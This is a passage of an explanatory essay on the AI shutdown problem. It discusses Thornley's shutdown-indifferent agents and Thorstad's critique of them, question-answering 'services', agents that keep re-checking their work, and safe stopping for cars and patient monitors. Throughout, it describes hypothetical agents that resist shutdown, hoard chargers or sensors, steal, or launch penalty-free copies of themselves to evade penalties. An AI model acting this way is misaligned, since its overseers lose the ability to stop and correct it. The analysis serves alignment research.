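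In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness leaves out a loss in value. In one of the grids, the agent has time to reach a coin worth 2, or it can press the button and reach a coin worth 4. An ordinary agent always presses the button and collects 4. The indifferent agent presses it half the time and averages 3, yet it gets a perfect score for usefulness. If the distant coin were worth 100, the ordinary agent would average 100 and the indifferent agent 51. Cullen and colleagues accept that the total value of coins is closer to what people mean by usefulness, but an agent that maximised it would prefer longer runs and might resist shutdown.

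Indifference can also make an agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 legally or steal $2. If it works legally, it has a 99% chance of staying on to earn another $100. If it steals, that chance is 1%. The expected value is therefore $100 for working and $3 for stealing. The indifferent agent steals, because stealing gives it an extra dollar whether or not someone shuts it down early. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and retrain it to care about the law. This is an advantage over an agent that resists shutdown, but it helps only if the first reckless act does little damage.

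Under Thornley's design, what an agent does after finishing a task depends on its preferences among runs of the same length. An agent that wants more paperclips will keep making them until someone stops it, so the design solves the problem of agents resisting shutdown but doesn't make them stop on their own. It doesn't prevent hoarding either. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so a run in which the battery dies can be the same length as one in which it doesn't. The robot rewarded for each active step would still collect spare chargers, although it wouldn't give anything up to prevent the signal.

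Thorstad suggests that an agent could instead have a conditional preference. His dog prefers eating something disgusting to dropping it, but prefers dropping it once asked. An agent could similarly prefer to carry on until someone asks it to stop. The request is also evidence that carrying on would do harm. Such an agent stays useful, but it has to care about what people want or the harm they fear. Thornley designed his proposal for cases in which training has failed to produce this concern.

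### Systems that only answer questions

A different approach is to build a system that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that isn't an agent. It could speed up researchers' work and serve as a guardrail on AI agents that other people build.

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) had earlier proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services. The Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service, for example, returns the translated text and then does nothing until the next request. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described agents as useful products of this technology but not its centre.

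The weak point is the software around the model. If a program prompts the model every minute for the action that would earn the most money, and then carries out that action, the two together behave like an agent that never stops, even if the model has no drive to continue. People could limit the number of prompts or approve each action, but that would make the combined system slower than a rival agent.

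### The agent that keeps checking

An agent that has finished its task may still doubt that it succeeded. Conitzer raises this problem for shutdown-seeking AI. If the button didn't really turn the AI off, the AI might press it many times or gather resources to make sure the first press had worked.

Suppose an agent is 99% certain that it has done its job, and success is worth 1. If something is wrong, a check finds it nine times out of ten, and the agent can then repair it. Each check that finds nothing leaves less to gain from the next:

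| Checks so far, all clear | Certainty of success | Gain from one more check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.009 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 99.99% | 0.00009 |
| 3 | 99.999% | 0.000009 |

The gain from another check never reaches zero, so if checking has no downside, the agent should check forever. This holds only if the agent's goal depends on the final outcome. The delivery robot got its reward on the step when it put the parcel down, and no later check can change that. An agent that couldn't repair anything would also gain nothing by checking, since a clear result would raise its estimate and a fault would lower it, leaving it at 99% on average. It would keep checking only if it valued certainty for its own sake.

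The agent stops checking after two clear results if each check carries a penalty of 0.0005. It also stops then if it counts the job as done at a threshold of 99.95% certainty, though either method can fail.

The right penalty for each check depends on the stakes. At 0.01 per check, the agent wouldn't check at all, and one job in a hundred would stay faulty. If success were worth 1,000 and each check caught only 1% of faults, a penalty of 0.0005 would allow more than 500 checks. An agent might also avoid the penalty by launching a copy of itself that has no penalty and leaving the checking to the copy. To prevent this, the designers would have to penalize the agent for whatever its copies do.

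A threshold fails if the agent can't reach it. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the agent's camera is stuck on an old image that shows no fault. However often the agent looks, its certainty stays at about 99.9%, so it has a reason to find another camera. Certainty can also fall over time. If there is a 0.01% chance each minute that someone moves the parcel, an agent that starts at 99.99% drops to 99.95% in about four minutes and soon has to go back to look. Designers can avoid this decline by making the goal that the agent has delivered the parcel, instead of that the parcel remains on the shelf.

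A threshold also doesn't rule out drastic measures. The agent could meet it by guarding the shelf all night, just as it could by taking two quick looks. Adding a small penalty favours the quick looks, provided that the agent can reach the threshold and the penalty covers everything the agent sets in motion.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

It isn't always safe for an agent to stop acting. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs five seconds and 75 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the program driving it stops sending commands, nobody steers or brakes. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* cites Carey and Everitt's standard for safe shutdown. One condition of that standard is that shutting down is never harmful, and a moving car doesn't meet it by default.

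Engineers can make the car meet this requirement by defining the driving task as lasting until the car is parked, so that a request to stop starts a stopping procedure. They can also add a separate, simpler system that brakes if the main program stops responding. In either case, the driving program has a reason to act for those five seconds and none once the car is parked.

A monitor on night watch is harder to stop safely, because the danger can come at any time. Suppose it tracks a patient's breathing until six in the morning and calls a nurse if the breathing stops. It may do nothing visible all night, but it has to stay on. Its standing duty gives it reasons to act on particular events. Reading the sensor every second is part of that duty because a reading can change what the monitor should do. An activity goal, by contrast, gives an agent a reason to act even when no event requires it.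 A monitor rewarded for varied behaviour would have a reason to call the nurse while the patient was breathing normally.

One way to distinguish a duty to monitor a patient from a goal of staying active is to let an equally good monitor take over. An agent with only the duty loses nothing, since the patient is just as safe, but one with an activity goal loses whatever it could have gained by continuing.

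A standing duty can still give an agent a reason to resist shutdown. If the monitor's goal is that no patient should ever stop breathing unnoticed, turning the monitor off without a replacement makes it more likely that one will. The same goal could lead it to seek more sensors, spare power supplies and control over who enters the ward. A narrower duty could avoid this by giving the monitor a reason to call the nurse if a patient stops breathing while it is on, but no reason to stay on. The monitor then wouldn't protest if someone unplugged it by accident, but an alarm at the nurses' desk could sound whenever its signal disappeared.

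### What would make a drive necessary

A safe agent would need a drive toward continued action only if it faced dangers that no task, standing duty or stopping procedure covers, and if timers, people and other systems could not wake it in time. The drive would also have to make the right action more likely, which is doubtful because an agent that values action regardless of the results has as much reason to swerve a car as to steer it safely. Finally, the benefit would have to outweigh the danger that the agent resists people who try to stop it.

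A need to learn wouldn't be enough to justify an open-ended drive, since an agent can explore for the sake of its task. The strongest case for such a drive is an agent with a permanent limitation, like the simulated bird that couldn't remember where it had looked for worms. A night-watch robot with the same limitation might guard a building better if it had a lasting drive to try doors it hadn't tried recently. But its designers could give it a list of the doors it had checked, or make the drive apply only until dawn. The robot would need an open-ended drive only if they could do neither.
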